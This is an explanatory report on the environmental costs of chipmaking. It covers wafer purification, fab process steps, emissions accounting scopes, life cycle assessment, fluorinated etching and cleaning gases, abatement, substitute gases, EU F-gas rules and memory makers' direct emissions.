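# The Environmental Cost of Making Chips: Carbon, Fluorinated Gases, Wet Chemicals and Ultrapure Water

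## How chips are made and how their environmental burdens are counted

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The most complex chips hold tens of billions of transistors, the switches a computer uses to store and process data, and the wires that connect them. Specialised factories, called fabs, build these circuits on discs of very pure silicon. Fabs use electricity, gases, liquid chemicals and water, and most of the gases, chemicals and water leave as exhaust, wastewater or solid waste. The power stations that supply the fab, and the mines, refineries and chemical plants behind its materials, add further environmental burdens. Any figure for a chip's total burden therefore depends on how much of this supply chain is counted.

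Chip production has two stages. In the front end, a fab builds many copies of a circuit on a disc called a wafer. In the back end, manufacturers cut the wafer into chips, test them and enclose them in protective packages. *Chip Production's Ecological Footprint* (Hess, 2024), a study for the European think tank interface, cites estimates that the front end uses 4 to 13 times as much energy as the back end. Many companies run both stages and publish a single total, which makes this ratio hard to check.

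### From quartz to wafer

The silicon in a wafer starts as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Producers heat the quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon metal that is 98 to 99 percent pure. They then turn the metal into a gas and deposit it as polysilicon, which has a purity of nine nines (99.9999999 percent). Next they melt the polysilicon and slowly draw a single crystal out of the melt, which raises the purity to at least eleven nines, or no more than about one foreign atom in a hundred billion. Finally, they saw the crystal into wafers, typically 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick, and polish them until they are extremely smooth.

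Each of these stages needs a lot of heat, and the first releases carbon oxides directly. Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues showed in *Purer than pure* (2025) that electronics used only 41,000 of the 4.1 million tonnes of quartz extracted in 2019. A wafer's environmental burden comes mainly from purification. The same is largely true of the other materials a fab buys, since higher purity requires more processing, energy and water at the supplier's plant.

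### Building the circuit in layers

A fab builds the circuit upward from the wafer's surface. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the usual sequence in a 2024 environmental assessment of US fab expansions. The work takes place in cleanrooms because a speck of dust can ruin a transistor. Fans drive the air through fine filters, and chillers and humidifiers keep temperature and moisture steady. This equipment runs around the clock whether the fab is full or half empty, which makes it harder for analysts to divide the fab's electricity use among its wafers.

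The first layer is usually an oxide. After a chemical clean, the wafer enters a furnace, where oxygen or water vapour turns the surface silicon into a thin film of silicon dioxide. These steps use heat, gas and cleaning chemicals, and produce hot exhaust and dirty rinse water.

Deposition adds further conducting and insulating films. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer and leave a solid layer. In physical vapour deposition, atoms from a solid target settle on the wafer. Material also builds up on the chamber walls and could flake onto later wafers. The fab therefore feeds in a fluorinated gas and breaks it apart in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and the freed fluorine removes the residue. Some of the fluorinated gas leaves unreacted in the exhaust. Some deposition processes also release nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas.

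In lithography, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive mixture of polymer, sensitiser and solvent, and projects the circuit pattern onto it with ultraviolet light. In the most commonly used type of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, and a liquid developer washes them off. The step consumes electricity, resist, solvent and developer. It gives off solvent vapour, and its wastewater can contain PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorinated substances that ordinary treatment does not break down.

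Etching then cuts the pattern into the layer below, wherever the resist no longer protects it. Wet etching uses chemical baths, which leave spent chemicals behind. Dry etching uses a plasma, often of a fluorinated gas, and can cut much narrower features. Its exhaust contains both unreacted gas and new compounds formed in the plasma. Afterwards the fab strips the remaining resist, cleans the wafer with acids or solvents and rinses it with ultrapure water, which has had almost all impurities removed. The rinse water carries the chemicals away, so cleaning accounts for much of a fab's wastewater.

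To make working transistors, the fab also has to change how well parts of the silicon conduct. An ion implanter fires charged atoms of arsenic, phosphorus or another element into chosen areas, and a burst of heat activates them. The gases that supply these atoms are highly toxic but used in small quantities. The fab then adds metal wiring, today mostly copper, which leaves used plating solution as waste. Once a layer is complete, a machine presses the wafer against a pad and polishes it flat with a chemical slurry. This step produces spent slurry and more rinse water.

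Then the cycle starts again. Roussilhe and colleagues report that chips of the early 2000s had three or four layers of copper wiring, while recent processors have more than 20. According to Hess, the whole front end takes three months or longer and involves more than 1,000 steps, over 50 types of equipment and around 300 chemicals. A wafer's environmental burden grows with chip complexity mainly because these steps are repeated. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), which models the fluorinated compounds attributable to computing hardware, counts each additional round of lithography, etching and deposition as another source of emissions. NIST adds that very narrow lines can require several rounds of patterning and etching for a single layer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints finer lines with shorter-wavelength light. Each exposure uses far more electricity, but the fab may need fewer exposures, and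 so less water and fewer chemicals.

Lithography, etching and deposition tend to use the most energy. The vacuum pumps, cleanroom air handling and bulk gas supply that support these steps also use energy. A modern fab can consume up to 50,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour to keep moisture and oxygen off its wafers, and producing that nitrogen takes electricity. NIST attributes about 48 percent of a fab's water needs to the manufacturing process, 23 percent to cooling, 20 percent to equipment that removes hazardous gases from exhaust, and 9 percent to losses in purification. Abatement, the destruction or capture of exhaust gases before they leave the fab, therefore reduces emissions but increases water and energy use.

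### Dies, yield and packaging

A finished wafer holds a grid of identical circuits, called dies. Electrical tests mark the dies that fail, and then a saw or laser cuts the wafer into individual dies. The share that works is called the yield. Yield affects every per-chip figure because the fab uses the same gas, power and water on failed dies as on working ones, and the impact of the failures is counted toward the working dies.

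Defects lower the yield of large dies most. If defects fall at random with an average density D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−A·D) under the Poisson model. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 percent of one-square-centimetre dies work, compared with about 45 percent of eight-square-centimetre dies. Manufacturers keep actual yields secret, and they salvage many flawed dies by switching off the damaged part and selling the rest as a cheaper product. Outside analysts must therefore guess the yield, and their guess can double the estimated environmental burden per chip.

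Analysts also need to know the node, which is the generation of the manufacturing process. Node names such as 7 nm and 3 nm once referred to a length on the chip but are now little more than labels. A newer node generally fits more transistors into each square centimetre and requires more manufacturing steps, so the burden per wafer can rise while the burden per transistor falls.

In the back end, machines thin the wafer from behind, cut it into dies, attach each good one to a base with electrical contacts, and seal it. Thinning adds to the burden from fluorinated gases, because fabs often clean the back of the wafer with a fluorinated plasma. Package materials, including copper, solder and plastic, also add to the chip's total environmental burden.

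High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, has made the two halves harder to separate. It is a stack of several memory dies connected by metal-filled holes that run vertically through the silicon. Manufacturers mount these stacks right beside the processor in an accelerator, a chip for AI computation. The accelerator is sold as one component but contains dozens of dies from different fabs and often different companies. A study that covers only the processor die leaves out most of the dies in the package.

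### Carbon dioxide equivalent and the three scopes

To add a kilogram of one greenhouse gas to a kilogram of another, an accountant needs a common unit. Global warming potential (GWP) supplies the exchange rate. It is the warming effect of one kilogram of a gas, summed over a fixed number of years, divided by the warming effect of one kilogram of carbon dioxide over the same period. Multiplying the mass of a gas by its GWP gives carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e:

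CO2e = mass of gas 1 × GWP of gas 1 + mass of gas 2 × GWP of gas 2 + …

One kilogram of a gas with a GWP of 10,000 counts as ten tonnes of carbon dioxide. Several fluorinated gases used in fabs have GWPs in that range, so even small quantities can add substantially to a fab's carbon account.

GWPs are usually calculated over 100 years, but Hess notes that the same gases would have different values over 20 or 200 years. Some fluorinated gases last for tens of thousands of years, so a 100-year GWP covers only a small fraction of their time in the atmosphere. Scientists also revise the values occasionally, so two reports on identical emissions can differ if they use different editions of the GWPs.

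Companies sort their emissions into the three scopes of the GHG Protocol, a standard-setting body that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development founded in 1998. The *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* from interface applies these scopes to chip makers. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly. For a fab, this means escaped process gases and emissions from any fuel it burns on site. Fluorinated gases make up as much as 90 percent of a fab's Scope 1 emissions. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam and heat the company buys, and is usually the largest item that fabs report. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from making wafers, chemicals and machinery to generating the electricity that customers use to run the chips.

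An emission's scope depends on the reporting company's relation to it, so the same tonne of gas appears under different scopes in different companies' reports. Fluorinated gas from a fab is scope 1 for the fab's owner and scope 3 for a firm that designs chips and pays the fab to make them. Electricity used in a data centre is scope 2 for the operator and scope 3 for the chip maker. Adding up the full totals of several companies in one supply chain therefore counts some emissions two or three times.

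Scope 3 is also the least reliable of the three. It has 15 categories, and companies may choose which to report. Hess reviewed the reports of the 20 largest chip manufacturers and found that three included purchased machinery and other capital goods in 2016, and eight did in 2022. Hardly any reported emissions after the sale. A company that discloses more will appear to emit more than a competitor that discloses less, and a year-to-year rise may only mean that a company reported more categories.

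Besides being grouped by scope, emissions are divided into embodied and operational carbon. Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas released in making, moving and disposing of hardware, and operational carbon comes from running it. Manufacturing tends to account for most of a phone's emissions because the phone draws little power, while operation tends to account for most of the emissions from a server that runs around the clock on a fossil-heavy grid.

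### Two ways to count electricity

Under Scope 2 rules from 2015, a company with contracts for particular kinds of power has to publish two emissions figures. The location-based figure is its electricity consumption multiplied by the average emissions per unit of electricity on its grid. The market-based figure depends on the company's purchases, so if it has bought certificates from wind or solar plants, it may count the matching electricity as emission-free, although the physical supply to its fab is unchanged.

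The certificate can come from a generator far from the fab. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* gives the example of a building in California that covers its night-time consumption with daytime certificates from Texas, which the current rules allow. It also describes a form of double counting, in which one company claims a wind farm's output through certificates while its neighbour uses the grid average, which still includes that output. Using a "residual mix", the grid average minus all claimed generation, would prevent this, but many places have no such figure.

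This matters for chip makers because, as Hess reports, certificates account for 84 percent of the industry's renewable energy. Hess argues that buying certificates separately from the power itself does not necessarily lead anyone to build a new wind or solar plant. Long-term contracts with specific projects have a better record of doing so. A market-based figure shows what a company has bought, but the location-based figure is a better guide to the emissions of the power stations that actually serve a fab.

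The GHG Protocol has proposed stricter rules, under which large organisations would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour and use only those from plants that could plausibly deliver to their grid. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) records nearly 1,100 responses and low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. In July 2026 its standards board asked for more work on several alternative market-based approaches. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) gave 2027 as the expected date of the new standard.

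### Life cycle assessment

Company reports cover a year of business. To assess the environmental burden of a single product, analysts use life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised method that can include water use, toxicity and other effects as well as carbon. They first choose a functional unit to which all results refer, such as one square centimetre of processed wafer, one working chip, or a given amount of computing over several years. They also set a system boundary, which defines the processes included. A gate-to-gate study covers only the fab, a cradle-to-gate study runs from raw materials to the finished product leaving the factory, and a cradle-to-grave study adds use and disposal.

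The analyst next compiles an inventory, a list of every flow of material and energy across that boundary, per functional unit. Few analysts can measure every flow, so most inventories mix data from different sources. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of Google's machines, combined parts lists and suppliers' own data with industry averages. If a fab makes many products at once, the analyst also needs a rule for dividing its electricity and gas among them, such as by wafer area or number of layers. Factors such as GWP then convert the flows into environmental effects.

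An LCA that shares out existing emissions in this way is attributional, as are company inventories under the GHG Protocol. A consequential study estimates how total emissions would change as a result of a decision, such as ordering another thousand chips. The two results can differ widely. The cleanroom fans would run with or without the extra order, and the additional electricity might come from a gas plant even if the grid is fairly clean on average. If a chip has an attributional footprint of 20 kilograms, buying one fewer would therefore not necessarily cut emissions by 20 kilograms.

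A hypothetical fab illustrates how much a chip's carbon footprint depends on which emissions are counted. For each wafer, the fab uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits half a kilogram of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, resulting in 500 kilograms of CO2e. It also releases 10 grams of a gas with a GWP of 10,000, equivalent to another 100 kilograms. Producing the bare wafer, the chemicals and a share of the machinery adds 200 kilograms. The wafer holds 50 dies, of which 40 work. Packaging adds 4 kilograms per chip, and the memory stacks beside the chip add 16. The fab has bought certificates for all its electricity, but its suppliers have bought none.

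| What the study counts | Location-based (kg CO2e) | Market-based (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Fab only, per die on the wafer | 12 | 2 |
| Fab only, per working die | 15 | 2.5 |
| With bare wafer, chemicals and machinery | 20 | 7.5 |
| With packaging | 24 | 11.5 |
| With memory stacks | 40 | 27.5 |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, although the fab is unchanged and the arithmetic is correct in every row. The second row changes the functional unit, the next two widen the boundary, and the last covers a different product, the complete accelerator package. Certificates remove the largest item in the fab's account but do not reduce the 10 grams of escaped gas, which make up a sixth of the fab's location-based total and all of its market-based total.

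## Fluorinated gases in etching and chamber cleaning

Fabs use fluorinated gases as a source of fluorine, which can turn solid silicon into a gas. Four fluorine atoms combine with one silicon atom to form silicon tetrafluoride, and vacuum pumps draw it out of the chamber:

Si + 4 F → SiF4

This reaction needs little heat because silicon bonds much more strongly to fluorine than to other silicon atoms. Silicon dioxide is more resistant, since the fluorine has to break strong bonds between silicon and oxygen:

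SiO2 + 4 F → SiF4 + O2

Charged particles from the plasma speed up the reaction by striking the surface and weakening its bonds. If the gas contains carbon, the carbon also removes oxygen as carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide.

Most fabs buy their fluorine in stable compounds such as nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) and carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), and use a plasma to break the molecules apart. Pure fluorine gas (F2) would supply the same atoms, but it is toxic and corrosive, and many materials catch fire in it. The stable compounds are easier to store, but they also last a long time in the atmosphere because the chemical reactions that remove most air pollutants within days or years hardly affect them.

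### Etching and cleaning

An etching plasma has to cut a narrow, steep-walled hole in one material without damaging the materials around it. An electric field drives charged particles straight down, so the bottom of the hole etches faster than the walls. Gases that contain carbon also leave a thin polymer film that protects the walls.

The choice of gas depends on the material being etched. Octafluorocyclobutane (c-C4F8) is rich in carbon and deposits a lot of fluorocarbon film. In trifluoromethane (CHF3), hydrogen captures some of the fluorine, which slows the etching of bare silicon and helps the plasma remove oxide selectively. Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) supplies plenty of fluorine and no carbon, and etches silicon quickly. Manufacturers alternate SF6 with c-C4F8 to make very deep holes, including the ones that connect the dies in a stack of high-bandwidth memory.

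The fab takes the wafers out before cleaning a chamber, so the gas doesn't have to etch a pattern. Removing thick deposits from the walls takes a lot of gas. Even if every fluorine atom reacted, removing one kilogram of silicon would take 3.4 kilograms of NF3. The fab can generate the plasma inside the chamber or in a separate upstream unit called a remote plasma source. A remote source can break up nearly all the NF3 before it reaches the chamber, because engineers can run it at high power without exposing the chamber walls to charged particles.

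In etching, much more of the gas passes through intact. Pumps continuously remove it along with the reaction products, so each molecule spends only a short time in the plasma, and some of the fragments recombine. A more intense plasma would break up more molecules but could ruin the pattern. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes default values for the share of gas left unreacted in etching. In one set, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the share is 70 percent for CF4, 40 percent for C2F6 and CHF3, and 20 percent for NF3, SF6 and c-C4F8.

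The exhaust also contains fluorinated gases that form during processing. CF4 is the most common of these by-products because its carbon-fluorine bonds are very strong, so loose molecular fragments tend to end up as CF4. Even NF3, which has no carbon, can produce CF4 when its fluorine reacts with carbon in the photoresist or in the film on the wafer. CF4 can also form when fabs clean deposition chambers, and *Semiconductor Digest*, a trade magazine, reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has added emission factors for this source.

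### The main gases and their warming effect

According to EPA, the high-GWP gases that the industry uses are NF3, SF6, perfluorocarbons such as CF4 and C2F6, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as CHF3. The lifetimes and GWPs below come from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021).

| Gas | Main use in a fab | Lifetime (years) | GWP over 100 years | GWP over 500 years |
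|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | Chamber cleaning, some etching | 569 | 17,400 | 18,200 |
| CF4 | Etching; also a by-product | 50,000 | 7,380 | 10,600 |
| C2F6 | Etching, older chamber cleaning | 10,000 | 12,400 | 17,500 |
| C3F8 | Chamber cleaning | 2,600 | 9,290 | 12,400 |
| c-C4F8 | Etching, protection of hole walls | 3,200 | 10,200 | 13,800 |
| CHF3 | Etching of oxides | 228 | 14,600 | 10,500 |
| SF6 | Fast and deep etching of silicon | about 1,000 | 24,300 | 29,000 |

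The time horizon can change which gas looks worse. Hess points out that CHF3 has a higher GWP than CF4 but leaves the atmosphere sooner. Over 100 years, a kilogram of CHF3 causes about twice as much warming as a kilogram of CF4. Over 500 years the two are almost equal, and beyond that CF4 is worse. A fab that replaced CHF3 with the same amount of CF4 would lower its reported carbon footprint but emit a gas that stays in the atmosphere longer.

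GWPs also have a large uncertainty, which the IPCC estimates at plus or minus 33 percent for CF4 over 100 years. Updates to the official values have smaller effects. The US reporting rule used a GWP of 17,200 for NF3 until reporting year 2023 and has used 16,100 since then, a drop of 6 percent. *ForgetMeNot* uses 25,200 for SF6, about 4 percent above the value in the table.

Estimates of a gas's lifetime can change more than estimates of its GWP. An archived EPA table, based on the IPCC's 2007 report, gives SF6 a lifetime of 3,200 years, more than three times the current estimate. Its 100-year GWP has hardly changed because most of the gas would still be in the air after a century under either estimate.

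EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024) reports that fabs also release nitrous oxide (N2O). They use it mainly as a source of oxygen when depositing oxide films. Its GWP is 273, so 64 kilograms of N2O have the same warming effect as one kilogram of NF3.

Heat-transfer fluids, which EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* page lists alongside the process gases, are another source of emissions. These fluorinated liquids keep process equipment at a steady temperature, and some evaporate through leaks or during refilling. Perfluorotributylamine, a common example, has a GWP of 8,490 and lasts about 1,000 years in the atmosphere. Some hydrofluoroethers with much lower GWPs, such as HFE-7100 (460) and HFE-7500 (13), can replace such fluids in certain equipment. Abatement equipment on the process exhaust does not catch vapour that escapes from a cooling circuit elsewhere in the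 building.

### From C2F6 to NF3

In the 1990s, fabs mostly cleaned their deposition chambers with C2F6 in a plasma inside the chamber. Many later switched to NF3 with a remote plasma source. Semiconductor Digest says NF3 has less impact than the perfluorocarbons it replaced and credits the switch with a massive reduction in the industry's carbon footprint. NF3 has a higher 100-year GWP per kilogram than C2F6, so the benefit comes from how little of it escapes.

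The IPCC's 2006 guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories assumed that 60 percent of the C2F6 used in cleaning left the chamber unreacted, compared with 2 percent of the NF3 in remote-plasma cleaning. The two gases contain about the same proportion of fluorine by weight, so comparing equal masses is reasonable. Before any abatement, and with the GWPs in the table, the unreacted gas from 100 kilograms of C2F6 amounts to 744 tonnes of CO2e, and that from 100 kilograms of NF3 to 35 tonnes.

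The switch also changed which emissions were counted. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 originally covered perfluorocarbons and SF6 but not NF3, which countries added only for the period from 2013. Until then, the treaty did not cover the NF3 that a fab still emitted after switching to it.

Voluntary targets encouraged the change. In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, which represents the industry associations of the main chip-making regions, set a goal of cutting emissions of perfluorinated compounds to at least 10 percent below 1995 levels by 2010. It later reported a cut of 32 percent. Its target for 2020 was a 30 percent reduction from 2010 in emissions per square centimetre of wafer, so total emissions could still rise if the industry processed enough additional wafers.

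EPA ran a voluntary partnership with US manufacturers over the same period. EPA's *Basic Information* page put emissions at 4.6 million tonnes of CO2e in 2002, down 37 percent from 1999. The agency has since archived the partnership's publications and now tracks individual plants through mandatory reporting. More recent company figures, including those of the large memory makers, show how far growth in production has offset such reductions.

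### Calculating a fab's emissions

Few fabs measure every exhaust stream all year. Most calculate their emissions from the amount of gas they use. The IPCC's 2019 refinement of its inventory guidelines provides equations for this, which in simplified form are:

Unreacted gas emitted = C × (1 − U) × (1 − a × d × t)

By-product emitted = C × B × (1 − a × d × t)

C is the mass of gas the fab consumes, U is the fraction that the process uses up, and B is the mass of by-product formed per kilogram of gas. In the last bracket, which accounts for abatement, a is the share of the gas that goes to tools with abatement equipment, d is the fraction that the equipment destroys, and t is the equipment's uptime, the share of the tools' operating time when it works properly. The fab repeats the calculation for each by-product, because each has its own B and d.

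Suppose a fab uses 100 kilograms of NF3 for etching. EPA's default value leaves 20 percent unreacted. The IPCC's 2019 default factors add 6.7 kilograms of CF4, 1.4 kilograms of C2F6, 0.68 kilograms of CHF3 and traces of two other HFCs. Without abatement, the GWPs above give:

| Gas in the exhaust | Mass (kg) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreacted NF3 | 20 | 348.0 |
| CF4 | 6.7 | 49.4 |
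| C2F6 | 1.4 | 17.4 |
| CHF3 | 0.68 | 9.9 |
| CH2F2 and CH3F | 0.24 | less than 0.1 |
| **Total** | **29** | **425** |

By-products make up 77 tonnes, or 18 percent of the total. The 2006 guidelines gave no by-product factors for NF3 in etching, so an inventory based on them would have left out these by-products.

The case with abatement uses illustrative destruction rates of 95 percent for NF3 and 90 percent for each by-product. The result depends heavily on how many tools have abatement equipment and how reliably it runs.

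| Abatement | NF3 (tonnes CO2e) | By-products (tonnes CO2e) | Total (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 77 | 425 |
| 80 percent of the gas, 95 percent uptime | 97 | 24 | 121 |
| All of the gas, 95 percent uptime | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| All of the gas, no downtime | 17 | 8 | 25 |

Abatement equipment that destroys 95 percent of the NF3 reaching it eliminates only 72 percent of the fab's NF3 emissions if a fifth of the gas bypasses it and it is down 5 percent of the time. In this example, connecting the remaining tools would cut emissions by 76 tonnes, and then eliminating the downtime would cut them by another 20 tonnes.

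Default factors are averages over many processes, and an individual fab can differ from them considerably. The US federal regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website for customs regulations, requires fabs to count both input gases and by-products, but lets them choose between default factors and a stack test, which measures what leaves the exhaust stacks. A stack test captures the fab's actual processes and abatement only for the test period, so the fab still has to extrapolate to the rest of the year, when it may run other products or have more equipment failures.

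Etching recipes often combine several fluorinated gases, and there is no unique way to assign the CF4 in the exhaust to one of them. In its *Comments on EPA revisions to Subpart I of the GHG Reporting Rule* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade group, raised concerns about emission factors that violate the conservation of mass. It supported a method with separate factors for processes that use several gases. Separate factors should make emission totals more accurate, but they make it harder to tell how much a fab would reduce emissions by replacing one gas in the mixture.

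### Abatement

Abatement equipment breaks the remaining molecules apart and converts their fluorine into a form that water can capture. For CF4, the overall reaction with water vapour is:

CF4 + 2 H2O → CO2 + 4 HF

One molecule of carbon dioxide replaces one molecule of a gas with thousands of times the warming effect per kilogram. The hydrogen fluoride (HF) is highly toxic and corrosive, so a scrubber washes it out of the exhaust with water. Treatment plants usually add a calcium compound to the wastewater to turn the fluoride into solid calcium fluoride. Converting all the fluorine in 100 kilograms of NF3 would produce about 165 kilograms of calcium fluoride. Other industries use some of this material.

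The most common type of abatement burns the exhaust with natural gas or another fuel and then scrubs it. It can treat both fluorinated gases and flammable gases from deposition, which is useful because the same tool may emit both. But CF4 requires a much hotter flame than most other gases, so destroying it takes plenty of fuel and oxygen. The flame also emits carbon dioxide and can form nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

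The climate benefit outweighs the emissions from burning the fuel. Burning a kilogram of methane releases 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. In the example above, the best case avoids 400 tonnes of CO2e, which is what burning 145 tonnes of methane would emit.

Plasma abatement uses electricity instead of fuel. It breaks up the gas in an electric discharge and adds water vapour or oxygen so that the fragments do not recombine into the original compound. Small units can treat the exhaust of a single etching chamber before the vacuum pump adds nitrogen, which avoids using energy to heat the nitrogen. Larger flows need more power, so the climate benefit depends partly on how the electricity is generated. The HF still has to be removed by a scrubber.

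Catalytic systems pass the gas and water vapour over a catalyst that lets the reaction run at a lower temperature. This reduces energy use and the formation of nitrogen oxides. Dust and acidic gases can clog or damage the catalyst, so the exhaust usually needs washing before and after treatment. Operators must also replace the catalyst periodically. Catalytic systems suit large, steady flows from many tools better than small streams of changing composition.

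All three technologies require water to remove the HF. A fab can reuse part of the scrubber water, but fluoride and dissolved salts build up in it, so some has to go to treatment.

#### Rated and actual destruction

Suppliers rate abatement equipment by its destruction or removal efficiency, the share of a gas entering the unit that does not come out. Each rating applies to a specific gas at a specific flow rate. In a fab, several chambers may feed the same unit, and their combined flow can exceed the tested rate. Nozzles wear out or clog with silica dust. Operators may turn down the fuel to save money, or choose settings that destroy NF3 well but leave much of the CF4 intact.

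Measurement errors can hide the difference, because burners add air, fuel and nitrogen, which dilute the exhaust. If a flow of 100 litres a minute grows to 500, the concentration of CF4 falls by 80 percent even if the burner destroys none of it. A proper test must therefore measure the total flow, or add a known amount of a tracer gas and measure how much it is diluted.

Abatement can create CF4. In remote-plasma cleaning, much of the fluorine from NF3 leaves the chamber as F2. Semiconductor Digest reports that in burners that mix hydrocarbon fuel with the process exhaust, this fluorine can react with the fuel to form CF4. Even a small conversion rate would matter. If 1 percent of the fluorine in 100 kilograms of NF3 became CF4, the burner would emit 0.9 kilograms of CF4, equivalent to about 7 tonnes of CO2e. By comparison, the 2 kilograms of NF3 that remain unreacted after cleaning would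 amount to 1.7 tonnes of CO2e after 95 percent destruction.

The amount of CF4 that forms in practice is disputed. EPA proposed that fabs calculate these emissions with standard factors, and in 2022 SIA asked it to drop the requirement. SIA objected that the underlying data lacked peer review, relied on assumptions and did not appear to follow industry standards or EPA's own test protocol. These are good reasons to doubt a particular factor, but not to assume that emissions are zero, since the reaction is chemically plausible and the possible effect is large. Measuring the F2 entering and the CF4 leaving burners of several designs would settle the question. Fabs could avoid the problem by removing F2 before the flame or using equipment that burns no hydrocarbons.

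### Substitute gases

A gas that breaks down quickly in air could reduce emissions even where abatement fails. Hexafluorobutadiene (C4F6), an etching gas already in use, lasts about a day in the atmosphere and has a 100-year GWP of 0.004. Its carbon-rich fragments also protect the walls of deep holes, so it can partly replace c-C4F8. Its GWP alone suggests that it could solve the problem.

The by-products of C4F6 break down more slowly than the gas itself. Under the IPCC's 2019 default factors, 100 kilograms of C4F6 produces 6 kilograms of CF4, 6.3 kilograms of C2F6 and smaller amounts of CHF3 and c-C4F8. Without abatement, these add up to 154 tonnes of CO2e. The figure for the same mass of c-C4F8 is 334 tonnes, including the 20 percent of the gas that does not react. Replacing c-C4F8 with C4F6 therefore cuts emissions per kilogram by about half, although the saving per wafer also depends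 on how much of each gas the recipe needs.

The estimate depends strongly on the by-product factors. The 2006 guidelines assumed 30 kilograms of CF4 and 20 kilograms of C2F6 per 100 kilograms of C4F6, which would amount to 469 tonnes, three times the newer result. Because the GWP of the gas in the cylinder is a poor guide to total emissions, anyone testing a substitute should measure the whole exhaust and report emissions per wafer at the same etching quality.

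A gas with a short atmospheric lifetime can still harm the environment in other ways. Hexafluoropropene (C3F6) stays in the air for less than a week and has a GWP of 0.09, but its breakdown leads to trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent substance that collects in water. Replacing a greenhouse gas with a source of PFAS would be hard to evaluate because no measure like GWP puts the two harms on a common scale.

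For chamber cleaning, F2 is the most direct substitute. It has no significant warming effect of its own and contains only fluorine, the element needed for cleaning. Producers can make it on site from HF by electrolysis, which avoids transporting large quantities of compressed fluorine. The fab still needs leak detection and pipes and chamber parts that withstand F2. Switching to F2 would also have little climate benefit if a burner turned much of it into CF4, so the fab has to choose the cleaning gas and the abatement system together.

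Etching is harder to change because the gas affects the shape of every feature. A new recipe has to work with the existing resist, films and equipment without lowering the yield. One approach is to etch at very low temperatures, where HF or other carbon-free gases can cut deep holes and the cold helps protect the walls. This may reduce perfluorocarbon emissions, but the extra cooling uses energy. Hess estimated in 2024 that alternatives for cleaning could emerge within 5 to 10 years, while those for dry etching could take more than 15. On that timescale, fabs now under construction will still need abatement.

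### The EU's F-gas regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573 on fluorinated greenhouse gases* (2024) relies mainly on a quota for the HFCs that producers and importers may place on the EU market, but it exempts HFCs that a supplier delivers directly to a chipmaker for etching or for cleaning deposition chambers. The exemption applies only if the containers carry a label restricting the gas to this use. The quota falls from about 43 million tonnes of CO2e a year in 2025 and 2026 to zero in 2050. The regulation has applied since 11 March 2024, according to the European Commission's *F-gas legislation* page.

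The exemption covers only a small group of fab gases, the HFCs, which include CHF3, CH2F2 and CH3F. NF3, SF6 and the perfluorocarbons are not HFCs, so the quota does not apply to them. The annual report that chipmakers must file as recipients of exempt gases also covers only HFCs, so it includes their purchases of CHF3 but not of NF3, which is usually the main cleaning gas.

A more general rule prohibits intentional releases of any fluorinated gas listed in the regulation, including NF3, unless the release is technically necessary for the intended use. In that case, the operator must still take all technically and economically feasible measures to prevent the release as far as possible, including recapture. This could require a fab to install abatement, but the regulation sets no minimum destruction efficiency, share of tools or uptime for chipmaking. In the NF3 example, the same amount of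 gas can result in 121 or 25 tonnes of CO2e, depending on these details. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on what national authorities consider economically feasible.

The rules are more specific for a fab's cooling equipment. From 1 January 2027, suppliers may not place new chillers above 12 kilowatts on the EU market if the chillers use a fluorinated gas with a GWP of 750 or more, unless safety requirements at the site call for such a gas. No comparable limit applies to etching gases, which are much harder to replace.

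By 1 January 2030, the Commission must assess whether to bring chipmakers' HFCs under the quota. The direct cost would be modest at today's rate of 3 euros per tonne of CO2e, which producers and importers pay. The regulation uses a slightly older GWP of 14,800 for CHF3, so the charge for 100 kilograms would be 4,440 euros. Scarcity would be a greater concern for fabs, since they would compete with other users for a shrinking supply. The quota would still not affect NF3 or CF4 unless the EU extended it beyond HFCs.

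## Direct emissions of the memory makers SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers and the kind of memory used in HBM. In 2024 Samsung held 38 percent of the market, SK hynix 35 percent and Micron 22 percent, according to *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again*, a data brief from interface (Hess and Nowicka, 2026). All three also make NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Memory production requires particularly frequent etching and chamber cleaning, so fluorinated gases are a major source of these companies' Scope 1 emissions.

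### The trend since 2015

Hess and Nowicka's figures come from the annual reports of 29 chipmakers. Together, these companies directly emitted 15.4 million tonnes of CO2e in 2015 and 27.3 million in 2021. Their emissions fell 30 percent to 19.2 million tonnes by 2023, then rose 7 percent to about 20.5 million in 2024.

The 29 companies own 76.4 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. interface started with 59 large manufacturers and dropped 30, mostly because they published no report or no separate figures for chips. It estimated missing values only for Samsung, so some of the rise after 2015 may come from companies that had just begun to report.

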